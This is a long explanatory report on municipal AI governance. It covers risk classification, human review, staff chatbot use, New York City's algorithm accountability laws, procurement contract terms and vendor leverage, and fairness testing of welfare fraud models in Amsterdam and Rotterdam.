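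Somerville's proposed ban on AI-written police reports is narrower. Some police departments use software that turns body-camera audio into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign. An officer who testifies months later may not know which details she remembers and which the software supplied. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police in 2024 that it would not accept reports written with such tools. California passed a milder law in 2025 that requires police to disclose the use of AI in a report and keep the first draft. Police still save some time, and defence lawyers can compare the first draft with the final version.

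### Sorting the rest by risk

The council of Palm Desert, California, voted 5–0 in October 2026 for a policy that classifies uses of AI as low, moderate or high risk and varies the oversight accordingly (Makinen, 2026, *Palm Desert City Council passes new AI policy*).

Arlington requires extra checks for AI systems in its "heightened scrutiny" class, meaning those designed to make, or to be capable of changing, a decision that significantly affects someone's access to a government service. Before the city uses one, staff must write a risk assessment covering security, error rates, training data and possible discrimination. The city manager then approves or refuses the system in writing. The department also adopts rules for that system and trains everyone who will use it. The city has to keep these records, so a resident can request them under the Texas Public Information Act and see whether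 the manager has ever refused a system.

One weakness of the definition is that it exempts systems that perform "a preparatory task" before an assessment. Suppose a housing clerk uses software to summarise applications, and one summary leaves out the applicant's disability. The clerk still makes the decision, but without the most important fact. Another clause classifies systems by how much their outputs determine decisions, which might still cover the summary tool. A clearer rule would classify each tool by the worst harm a plausible error could do to a resident.

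### When a person must review the output

Austin requires human review for every use of AI. Arlington tells staff to check outputs in proportion to the risk and requires "meaningful human evaluation" for heightened-risk uses, but does not define the phrase. Human review can fail when the reviewer has too little time, sees only what the software shows, or has no real power to disagree.

This may have happened in Poland, where local job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The software may have been right most of the time, but clerks also had little time for each case, and some feared trouble with their supervisors. In a 2022 paper, the American scholar Ben Green examined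 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight such policies require. He also warned that the promise of review can make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift the blame to front-line staff.

Officials do not always follow an algorithm's advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-welfare tool to show some wrong risk scores to the staff who screen calls about possible abuse. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the screeners, who also had other information about the family, were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a 2023 paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported that 1,345 Dutch civil servants in an experiment followed an algorithm's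 advice no more readily than a human expert's. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, which may have made the participants unusually cautious.

These studies suggest that reviewers' working conditions matter more than a rule that merely requires "human review". For decisions about benefits or housing, a city could require the reviewer to read the file and record a provisional answer before she sees the software's. It could let her overrule the software without asking permission, and limit how many cases she handles in a day. The department could also add cases with known errors to the queue and publish how many the reviewers catch. All this takes staff time, perhaps enough to cancel the savings that justified the software. A city that can't pay for proper review shouldn't rely on human review as a safeguard.

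Culver City protects employees from discipline for an AI system's inaccuracies if they used it in good faith and followed the rules. This should make them more willing to report mistakes, but it also gives employees who review the system's output carelessly less reason to fear discipline.

### What staff may type into a commercial chatbot

At least one New York City agency and four mayoral offices used ChatGPT in 2025 for tasks such as drafting emails and suggesting interview questions, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The text ChatGPT writes may be harmless, but staff can reveal a resident's private information in their prompts.

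Arlington forbids staff to enter sensitive or personally identifiable information into AI systems that are open to the public or controlled by a third party, unless the technology department has approved it. A third party controls nearly every commercial chatbot, including paid versions with confidentiality terms, so in practice staff need the department's approval to enter such data into almost any of them. Dripping Springs, Texas, makes it easier for staff to tell which tools are allowed by attaching a list to its policy, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Summary* (2025). Arlington's employees must also be able to retrieve their prompts and the answers, because these may be public records. They must report any confidential data they enter into a public system.

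A city should also decide whether its rules apply when staff use AI for work on their own phones. Culver City's policy has conflicting clauses on this. One limits the policy to AI used on city systems or with city data, while another covers all work for the city, on any equipment.

### What residents are told, and who can stop a system

Arlington must post a standard state notice when an AI system interacts with the public or could change the outcome of an important decision. The notice goes on related applications, websites and public computer systems. The policy does not require one in the decision letter, where a rejected applicant is most likely to look. The applicant can ask the department's designated contact about the decision, and the city must offer some way to seek a remedy, but the policy sets no deadline for an answer.

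The policy also requires that staff be able to disable any AI system until they can fix harmful or inaccurate decisions, but it doesn't name the person who gives the order. In Culver City, a department head may inspect how the department uses AI and order staff to change or stop it. If a system no longer benefits residents and the city attorney's office agrees, the city must normally stop using it, gradually if a sudden halt would disrupt services. A stop order is easier to give if staff still know how to do the work by hand, so a city should write down the manual procedure before it installs the software.

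### New York City's long attempt

New York City first tried to regulate its own algorithms in 2017, when council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of systems used to target services or impose penalties. The council instead passed Local Law 49 of 2018, which created a task force to recommend rules but gave it no power to make agencies disclose their systems. Members asked for a list of the systems in use but never got one, and two of them, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained about this to the council in April 2019. The task force's report that November contained mostly general recommendations. Rashida Richardson edited a critical "shadow report" for the AI Now Institute, a research group, and now advises the city's deputy mayor for operations on technology.

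Mayor Bill de Blasio responded by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer. His successor, Eric Adams, published an AI Action Plan in October 2023, but the New York City Council says the plan's principles are voluntary and lack enforcement. The Council sponsors a rival approach, but state auditors later found much the same problem.

The council passed the GUARD Act, a package of three bills, on November 25, 2025. City & State (2025) called it at least the city's third such attempt in six years. All three are now law, and intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* lists them as follows:

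- Local Law 188 creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability.
- Local Law 193 provides for basic compliance standards for agencies' use of AI. The New York City Council (2025) explains that the office must set them for AI that affects the public, from development and purchase through to use.
- Local Law 195 requires a list of the AI systems that the office has assessed.

The office has broad formal powers. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), which summarises the main bill, it assesses the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, receives complaints from the public, takes "corrective action" and reports its findings to the mayor and council. The summary does not make clear whether the office could force a police commissioner to stop using a tool. The city's technology office had opposed an earlier version. In citymeetings.nyc's *feedback on introduction 199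 office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024), an official from the technology office warns that the bill could unintentionally dismantle existing work on risk assessment and overlap with the city's human rights commission.

The administration was supposed to create the office by June 2026. The budget includes $1.4 million for six employees, but City & State saw no sign of the office in July. At the end of August, City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that City Hall had announced nothing beyond saying the work was moving ahead. As of early December, the office does not appear to have published an assessment, a standard or a complaints procedure. Even fully staffed, it would have about one employee for every 14 of the 86 tools that agencies reported for 2025.

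A state audit covered in the same article found that some risk assessments still took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis". According to Smart Cities Dive, the August audit found that the city had only partly carried out each of the state's three 2023 recommendations. The city still had to write requirements for approving AI tools, define acceptable use, and set up procedures to monitor accuracy and bias. The GUARD Act could fix much of this, but the council can't run the office itself and can only press the mayor's administration to open it.

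### Delay and the burden on small towns

Rules like these can delay the use of helpful tools. A town clerk who wants captions for council meetings shouldn't have to wait months for a committee to approve them. A town with one part-time technician also can't copy New York's six-person office. But a lack of rules can also cause delay. The New York City Council says that, without central standards, agencies were on many occasions unable to deploy tools at all.

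Risk tiers address much of the complaint about delay. San Rafael, California's *AI Use Policy* (2025) lets the city's digital services director approve low-risk technology alone. The director consults the city clerk, the risk manager and the assistant city managers only on medium-risk and high-risk requests. This works if the director is willing to class a popular tool as high-risk. A second official could check a sample of the low-risk approvals each year.

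Small towns can also borrow most of their AI policy's text. More than 150 state and local agencies in the GovAI Coalition helped develop the draft that Culver City used for its policy. Dripping Springs based its policy mainly on the coalition's model, according to *Staff Report* (Alani, 2025). Writing from scratch takes longer. The council president in North Adams, Massachusetts, spent more than a year on a draft ordinance, even with other communities' texts to draw on, according to iBerkshires' *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems*.

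A city that copies another government's AI policy still needs people to carry it out. Eureka, California, modelled its policy largely on Sonoma County's, but GovTech reports that the training requirements remained broad because the city's insurance pool was still developing the courses. An insurance pool or a county government could also employ a reviewer for several towns to share. A small town that can't get such help would do better to keep AI out of decisions about benefits and housing than to adopt a review procedure that nobody has time to follow.

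## Buying AI systems

Vendors supply most of the AI that cities use, so a city has to put many of its rules into contracts. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) found that five of the seven American cities they studied could not build AI themselves. They interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in technology or innovation departments, and read the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates. They reached the cities through their own contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones. A typical small town probably checks its purchases less thoroughly than these cities did.

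### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose a city's housing department wants software that sorts tenants' repair requests by urgency. The main danger is that the software puts a request about a broken boiler in January at the back of the queue, perhaps because the tenant described the problem in Spanish.

At the start, every decision is still open, including whether to buy a tool at all. The housing department writes a scope of work for vendors, which sets out what the tool must do and how the city will measure its performance. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) recommends comparing an AI tool with a person doing the same task. The department should therefore have its clerks sort a few hundred old requests now and record their mistakes, because the comparison will be hard to make once those clerks have moved to other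 jobs.

Next the city can send vendors a request for information, which commits neither side. The answers show which vendors would share test results, while the department can still change its requirements. The department should bring its own questions, because sales staff may not volunteer their product's weaknesses. One employee told Johnson and colleagues that the risk of wrong answers never came up with the vendor during a recent chatbot purchase.

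For a large purchase, the city then publishes a request for proposals with its questions and scoring criteria. From this point it has to treat all bidders alike. If it later realises that it needs results from tests in Spanish, it must amend the request for everyone. If the bids are already in, it may have to start again.

The scoring criteria determine how much a vendor loses by withholding information. Washington gives up to 75 points for technical merit and 25 for price. The lowest bidder gets all 25 price points, and the others get fewer in proportion to their price. If one vendor bids $200,000 and another $250,000, the second gets 20 points (25 × 200,000 ÷ 250,000) and trails by five. Suppose the city reserves 25 of the technical points for testing and oversight, and rates each vendor on Washington's scale from 0 to 5. The cheaper vendor refuses to share its test results and gets a 1,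 worth 5 points. Its more open competitor gets a 4, worth 20. The cheaper vendor therefore loses 15 points by refusing, three times its advantage on price. If the city had reserved only 5 points for testing, the cheaper vendor would have lost 3 points and still been ahead.

A trial on the city's own data gives better evidence than a vendor's written answers. In the safest kind of trial, the city runs the software on old requests, so staff can compare its rankings with the clerks' without affecting any tenant. The trial needs its own contract, with a date for deleting the data and no automatic conversion into a paid subscription. Some vendors don't give access until the city signs the full contract. Three employees in the Johnson study regretted terms they had negotiated before harms appeared.

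A city loses most of its bargaining power once it signs a contract. It can then add a duty only if the vendor agrees, usually for more money. In the EU, even a change that both sides want generally requires a new tender if it might have attracted other bidders. These limits can last for years. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) found that American state governments' AI contracts ran for seven years on average.

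A city can refuse to accept software that fails a test written into the contract. A contract template from the City and County of San Francisco (2026) defines acceptance as the city's notice that the software meets the specifications in its documentation. If the documentation has no accuracy figure, software that ranks repairs badly could pass. A housing department buying software to rank repair requests could instead require it to catch at least 98% of emergencies in each language, using old requests that the vendor has never seen. The test would need a large sample, because a tool that misses one emergency in ten has about a 12% chance of catching every emergency in a test with only 20.

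Once the tool is in use, the city can enforce the contract it signed but can rarely get the vendor to agree to more. The vendor of one city's gunshot-detection system didn't share performance results or explain how to measure performance, so staff had to develop their own measures. To check the software, the housing department could have a clerk re-sort a random sample of requests every month without seeing the software's ranking.

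A city regains some leverage when a contract comes up for renewal, provided it can switch vendors. It should retest the tool well before the deadline for giving notice, and ask the vendor for a sample export of the city's data to see whether another company could use it. Sometimes the vendor fails first, as the company behind the Los Angeles school district's new chatbot did in 2024.

### What the main contract terms do

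| Term | Harm it addresses | What the clause should require |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data and tests | The city buys a tool that nobody has tested on people like its residents | Results by language, age or other relevant group, before signature |
| Audit rights | The vendor's accuracy claim is wrong and nobody can check it | Access to logs and the working system for the city or an outside tester |
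| Limits on reuse of data | The vendor trains its products on tenants' letters | No training without written consent, and deletion when the contract ends |
| Notice of model changes | An update changes the rankings overnight | Notice before the update, with time to retest |
| Incident notice | A fault already known in another city harms residents here | A report within a fixed number of days, wherever the fault appeared |
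| Liability | An injured tenant sues and the city pays alone | Payment by the vendor for harm its system causes |
| Suspension and exit | The city keeps using a faulty tool because leaving costs too much | A right to switch it off without penalty, and usable copies of the data |

Model terms in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) require a vendor to certify that it will not train models on agency or community data without explicit written consent. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025) treat the state's prompts, and whatever the AI generates from them, as state data, so a vendor cannot argue that the questions staff type into a chatbot are not the agency's data. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends that contracts also list forbidden uses. A housing department's contract, for example, could forbid anyone to search repair requests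 for evidence against tenants.

Washington's standard terms are stronger than most, but they have gaps. The city can order a vendor to stop using an AI system immediately and give it ten days to fix the problem. According to the handbook, vendors must report any change to their AI after the award, but the clause it relies on covers only "previously unreported" AI, and a vendor could argue that a new version of a reported model doesn't count. The vendor must update its fact sheet within 30 days of a substantive change, so the city might learn of it a month late. The incident clause requires the vendor to investigate when the contracting officer asks, so it does little for incidents the officer hasn't heard of.

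Vendors usually resist unlimited liability. The National Law Review describes a compromise called a supercap, a higher limit for specific kinds of harm. Suppose a city's repair software costs $200,000 a year, the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, and injured tenants win $2 million. The city would pay $1.8 million, or $1 million if a supercap raised the limit to five times the annual fees.

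AI contracts seem to contain few terms on transparency, fairness or accountability. Kim and Kesari studied 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classified 77% as standard boilerplate, 5.3% as dealing with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. That is about 200 provisions on transparency and 90 on fairness and accountability, an average of less than one of each per contract. These counts don't measure quality, and one good audit clause may be worth more than several vague ones. These are also state contracts, though cities often buy from the same vendors.

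Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. According to Kim and Kesari, neither the MiDAS contract nor the contract for its replacement had meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits. Better terms might have exposed the errors sooner, but only if the agency had used them. To check whether a city uses its contract rights, a resident can request the contract, the acceptance test report, and the vendor's latest notice of a model change. If there is no test report, the city may have relied on the vendor's claims about the system.

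### The GovAI Coalition's templates

Many American cities take their terms for buying AI from the GovAI Coalition. In 2023, companies were hesitant to answer questions from San José staff about privacy and data use. Other governments had the same trouble, so San José called a first meeting that November with about 50 agencies, according to the coalition's official page, *Government AI Coalition*. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. San José's council voted that month to turn it into an independent nonprofit. The coalition plans to take money from private sponsors, which could make it slower to criticise vendors, although Kim and Kesari note that vendors are not allowed to sit on its procurement committee.

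The coalition has two main purchasing tools. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, test results, bias and the conditions in which the system performs poorly. Its vendor agreement, an addendum that a city attaches to a contract, requires the vendor to fix AI incidents and give the city a way to monitor and audit performance. The coalition also publishes a template for an agency's own incident plan.

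Many vendors that fill in the FactSheet leave out the most useful facts. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure without giving a number. One vendor reported 90% accuracy from "internal testing" without describing the test. Another answered the question about performance with the time its customers saved on writing reports.

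Vendors told the researchers that competitors could get their methods through a public-records request. Some couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and didn't know what was in its training data. A city can avoid some of these problems by asking for test results, which reveal less about how a product works, or by running its own test, which doesn't require knowing the training data. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the sheet to start a conversation with a vendor, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the answers alone.

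There is much less evidence on whether vendors accept the agreement. Most cities in the Johnson study planned to use only the items they cared about most. The GovAI Coalition (2025) reported in August that its members had submitted more than 100 contracts for others to use, but a shared contract doesn't have to include the agreement's terms. The coalition does not appear to publish how many vendors have signed the agreement.

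### Amsterdam's clauses and the EU model

Amsterdam published standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems in 2020. The vendor must explain the system's purpose, the data behind it and the main design choices, and help the city explain individual results to the residents concerned. To protect trade secrets, the vendor can keep the code and other technical details from the public, but it must open them to an auditor. For example, a tenant could learn why her repair request ranked low without the vendor publishing its software.

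The EU's model clauses grew out of Amsterdam's. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission released the first versions in 2023 and the latest in March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other AI, and a commentary. The full version turns many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, into duties the supplier owes the buyer. A city can therefore demand these protections by contract now, before the Act's postponed high-risk requirements apply.

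The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are voluntary and carry a warning that they are not the Commission's official position. They are not a complete contract, so a city has to add its own terms on payment, acceptance and liability. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that the commentary gives buyers little help in fitting the clauses into a full contract. A large city's lawyers can do that, but a small municipality may struggle. Good evidence on how often suppliers accept the clauses is hard to find.

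### How AI arrives without a review

These safeguards work only if someone notices that the city is acquiring AI. Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI reaches cities outside formal bidding, through free subscriptions, purchasing cards, donations and contracts that another government negotiated. They based this on interviews and did not count purchases, so the true share is uncertain. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, describes several of the same routes. In one well-known case, Palantir donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans.

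If a city requires competitive bids only for purchases of $50,000 or more and reviews AI only during bidding, it could acquire three AI tools in a year without reviewing any of them.

| Route | What happens | Why nobody reviews it | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial | 25 planners try a document assistant for 60 days and upload 400 permit files, at a price of $0 | A planner accepts the vendor's terms online, and the city pays nothing | A review of every new AI tool, whatever its price |
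| Purchase below the threshold | A department subscribes to a tool for $3,900 a month, or $46,800 a year | The yearly price is $3,200 under the threshold, though three years would cost $140,400 | Counting the likely cost of renewals |
| Feature added to existing software | The city already pays $600,000 a year for office software, and an update gives all 3,000 users an AI assistant | The city held the bidding two years ago, and there is no new purchase | A duty to give notice, and a setting that keeps new features off until staff approve them |

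The city has spent only $46,800 more than before, and its most widely used tool added no cost. Purchasing codes often forbid a department to split one purchase into smaller ones to avoid bidding, but repeatedly renewing a subscription may not break that rule.

Some cities have closed these gaps. One city in the Johnson study sends even donations through a central purchasing review. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) allows an update to a product's functions to trigger a new AI review. It also advises agencies to make bidders report any AI they propose to use, even if the agency didn't ask for AI, and to check whether consultants are using it on the agency's behalf. San Rafael approves low-risk tools quickly, which gives staff less reason to use free accounts.

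### Whether cities can bargain with vendors

A city has some power over a company that depends on government customers. One drone vendor told a city about the limits of its technology, and the city changed its policy to avoid using the drones where they were inaccurate. In another city, a vendor claimed that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. That city required an AI review before purchase, and the official in charge had the authority to refuse, so the city didn't buy. Elsewhere, reviewers lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. A council could give reviewers this authority by requiring their signature before the city spends money.

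Large software firms are harder to influence. Six of the 19 employees described trouble disabling AI features in software that their cities relied on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, and several have cancelled contracts for licence-plate readers, but a city can replace a video-call service much more easily than the software that runs its email and files. British councils face a similar imbalance. One interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in UK local government, described councils as "at the mercy of vendors". The study puts Microsoft's contracts since 2018 at over £1 billion, nearly three times those of the second-largest supplier, Palantir.

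The US federal government is a much bigger customer than a city and has asked for more. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), a draft federal purchasing clause would require an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and restrict the system's ability to refuse requests. A city is unlikely to win such terms from a large AI firm. The draft clause also shows how a powerful buyer may use its position to remove a vendor's safeguards.

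Joint purchasing can give smaller governments more bargaining power. In a cooperative contract, one government runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and others then buy under the same contract. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in the dataset Kim and Kesari examined came through a single programme, NASPO ValuePoint. A town of 8,000 people can get the right to switch off new AI features this way, provided the lead government negotiated it. Otherwise, a town would have to negotiate that right itself, and cities in the Johnson study often adopted cooperative contracts without negotiating additional terms.

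The GovAI Coalition has not yet given its members much more influence over vendors, because they share documents but generally buy separately, and none has to reject a vendor that refuses the standard agreement. They would have more influence if a large group agreed on a few conditions, such as no training on residents' data and an off switch for new AI features, and sought bids together. A vendor that refused would lose the whole group's business. A town that can't wait for such a contract should ask whether the cooperative contract it plans to use allows a local addendum, and put its most important conditions there before signing.

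## Testing systems that make decisions about residents

Some software that cities buy or build helps decide whose benefit claim to investigate or who gets scarce housing first. A mistake can cost someone a month's rent, so a city should find out how often the system is wrong, and for which residents, before staff rely on it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions in a public employment system, notes that independent evaluations of systems in government use are comparatively rare.

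### Three numbers to ask for

Suppose a city runs software on 10,000 benefit applications, and 5% have a real problem, such as undeclared savings. The software flags 60% of those applications and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 1,900 | 2,200 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 7,600 | 7,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no problem whom the software flags, here 1,900 of 9,500, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a real problem whom it misses, here 200 of 500, or 40%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 300 of 2,200, or about 14%. This means roughly six out of seven people the city investigates have done nothing wrong.

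This software is right about 7,900 of the 10,000 applications, so a vendor could truthfully call it 79% accurate. But software that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate.

Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If half of the applications had a real problem, software with the same two error rates would have a precision of 75%. Testing software on suspicious old cases can therefore make it look much better than it will be on ordinary applicants.

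### Running the test

The city should first write down which decision the software will change and what then happens to the resident, for example that an investigator may demand her bank statements. It also has to define what counts as a "real problem". If some past investigators counted a missing payslip and others counted only hidden income, the software will learn a mixture of the two. An impact assessment, which EU law will require public bodies to carry out for many such systems, is a good place to record these choices.

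The next step is to measure current practice the same way. Suppose the city's caseworkers flag 700 of the 10,000 applications, and 300 of those have problems. The caseworkers catch as many problems as the software, but with 400 wrongful investigations instead of 1,900. Picking 2,200 applications at random would catch about 110 problems, so the vendor could still advertise the software as nearly three times better than chance.

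Then the city tests the software on past cases that its developers have not used. It also has to check the data. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) gives the example of an applicant who once had too much money to qualify for benefits and no longer does. If the city hasn't updated her file, the software will judge her on savings she has already spent. The city also knows the truth only about people it investigated, so to estimate how many problems the software misses, staff have to check a random sample of the applications nobody flagged.

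The city should calculate the error rates separately for men and women, for different nationalities and for any other group it has reason to worry about. To do this, it needs to know who belongs to each group, even if the software doesn't use that information. The rates are unreliable for small groups. If a group has only 50 blameless people in it, a false positive rate that is really 20% could easily show up in the test as 10% or 30%.

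If the results are good, the next step is a limited live trial. At first the software can score new applications without anyone acting on the scores. Later, staff can use it for a randomly chosen share of applications and handle the rest the old way, so the city can compare the results.

Before the trial starts, the city should publish the criteria for ending it. It might stop the trial if fewer than 40% of flags are right, if the software flags more people than caseworkers do, or if it wrongly flags any large group 25% more often than another. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, and someone outside the project should set them, because a team that has worked on a system for years will usually want more time to fix it.

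### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took many of these steps for a welfare system called Smart Check. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which came out of a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank records, summon applicants or, in some cases, visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's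 *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI to Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, because people must repay benefits they were not entitled to.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, including her assets, her past benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes how staff handled flagged applications. One enforcement employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision. The entry also lists assessments of data protection, human rights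 and the risks of AI.

The city's data-protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Comments from the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, led the city to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the experiment, which it considered a threat to fundamental rights and disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now cites the council's "valuable input" as an example of participation, but doesn't mention that the council wanted the project stopped. Elected city councillors learned of the live trial only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin.

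The city ran its first model on about eleven months of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they tended to wrongly investigate women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than people without Dutch nationality.

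To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had real problems and more weight to those with nothing wrong, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In a new test, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the team had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, warned officials that the model could still treat migrant women unfairly even if its results for migrants as a whole looked fine.

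The live trial lasted about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed, so it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children also fared worse, a bias the city had not checked for.

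The model probably flagged too many applicants because the score that triggered a flag was set too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the trial covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the men, a relative gap of 22% between the sexes would appear about one time in six even if the model treated them alike.

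The trial's design made the results harder to interpret. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the usual screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applicants. The Pulitzer Center article instead describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. The register entry fits the Lighthouse account better, since it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them.

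Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the trial in late November 2023, although some of the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city had set no numerical limit for stopping in the register entry, and had promised only to decide afterwards whether the new method was better for residents. The outcome therefore depended on Groot Wassink's judgment. He thought a biased system would be hard to defend, but a bolder alderman might have given the team the extra year. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

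The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still lists better detection and more equal treatment as advantages, but includes none of the trial's results.

### Rotterdam's untested model

Rotterdam had used a cruder system on people already receiving welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored them for risk of fraud and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *rotterdam risk score*, a project based on the published model. Lighthouse Reports found that the scores drew on people's mental health history, relationships and languages. Its *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that they also took account of clothing, and describes the system as targeting single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

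Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city therefore investigated people based on the model's scores for about four years without knowing whether the scores were biased. Amsterdam found similar faults in its own system before anyone faced an investigation. Rotterdam's scoring ended in 2021, two years before the press investigation that the Pulitzer Center article credits with forcing the city to suspend the system. Also in 2021, the city's Court of Auditors warned that the model could produce biased results.

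Outsiders learned partly by luck how the Rotterdam model worked. The city agreed to share the model with journalists and accidentally included the training data, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Amsterdam used a better method, in which journalists wrote their own tests, the city ran them on residents' records, and it shared only the totals. Other cities could offer researchers the same arrangement, though it requires some trust, and Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier figures.

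### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam tried to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly. This was a reasonable choice, but other measures gave different results for the same model. The figures below are from Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the model before correction.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
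| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the last, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes.

This happens when groups differ in their base rates, or how common real problems are in each group. Suppose a city has two groups of 1,000 applicants, with real problems in 100 cases in the first and 50 in the second. The software has equal error rates for both groups, catching 60% of the real problems and wrongly flagging 20% of blameless people. In the first group it makes 60 correct flags and 180 wrong ones, so 25% of its flags are correct. In the second it makes 30 correct flags and 190 wrong ones, so about 14%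 are correct.

The city could raise precision in the second group to 25% by cutting the wrong flags there from 190 to 90. But the false positive rate in that group would then be about 9%, compared with 20% in the first, and blameless people in the first group could fairly complain that the software flags them twice as often as blameless people in the second.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this conflict is unavoidable. If base rates differ between groups and the software makes mistakes, precision and both error rates cannot all be equal across groups. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once, though it can't close them all, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

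Base rates can be wrong. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, but those percentages depend on labels assigned by city staff, and the city admitted that the labelling was subjective. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants' paperwork more harshly, part of the difference would come from staff bias.

A city therefore has to choose a measure based on the harm it most wants to avoid. For investigations, the false positive rate is usually the best place to start, because it shows how often the system flags people who did nothing wrong. For a system that ranks people for help, false negatives matter more, since a person the system misses may spend the winter without a home. The choice is political, so elected councillors should make it in public, before they see which groups it favours.

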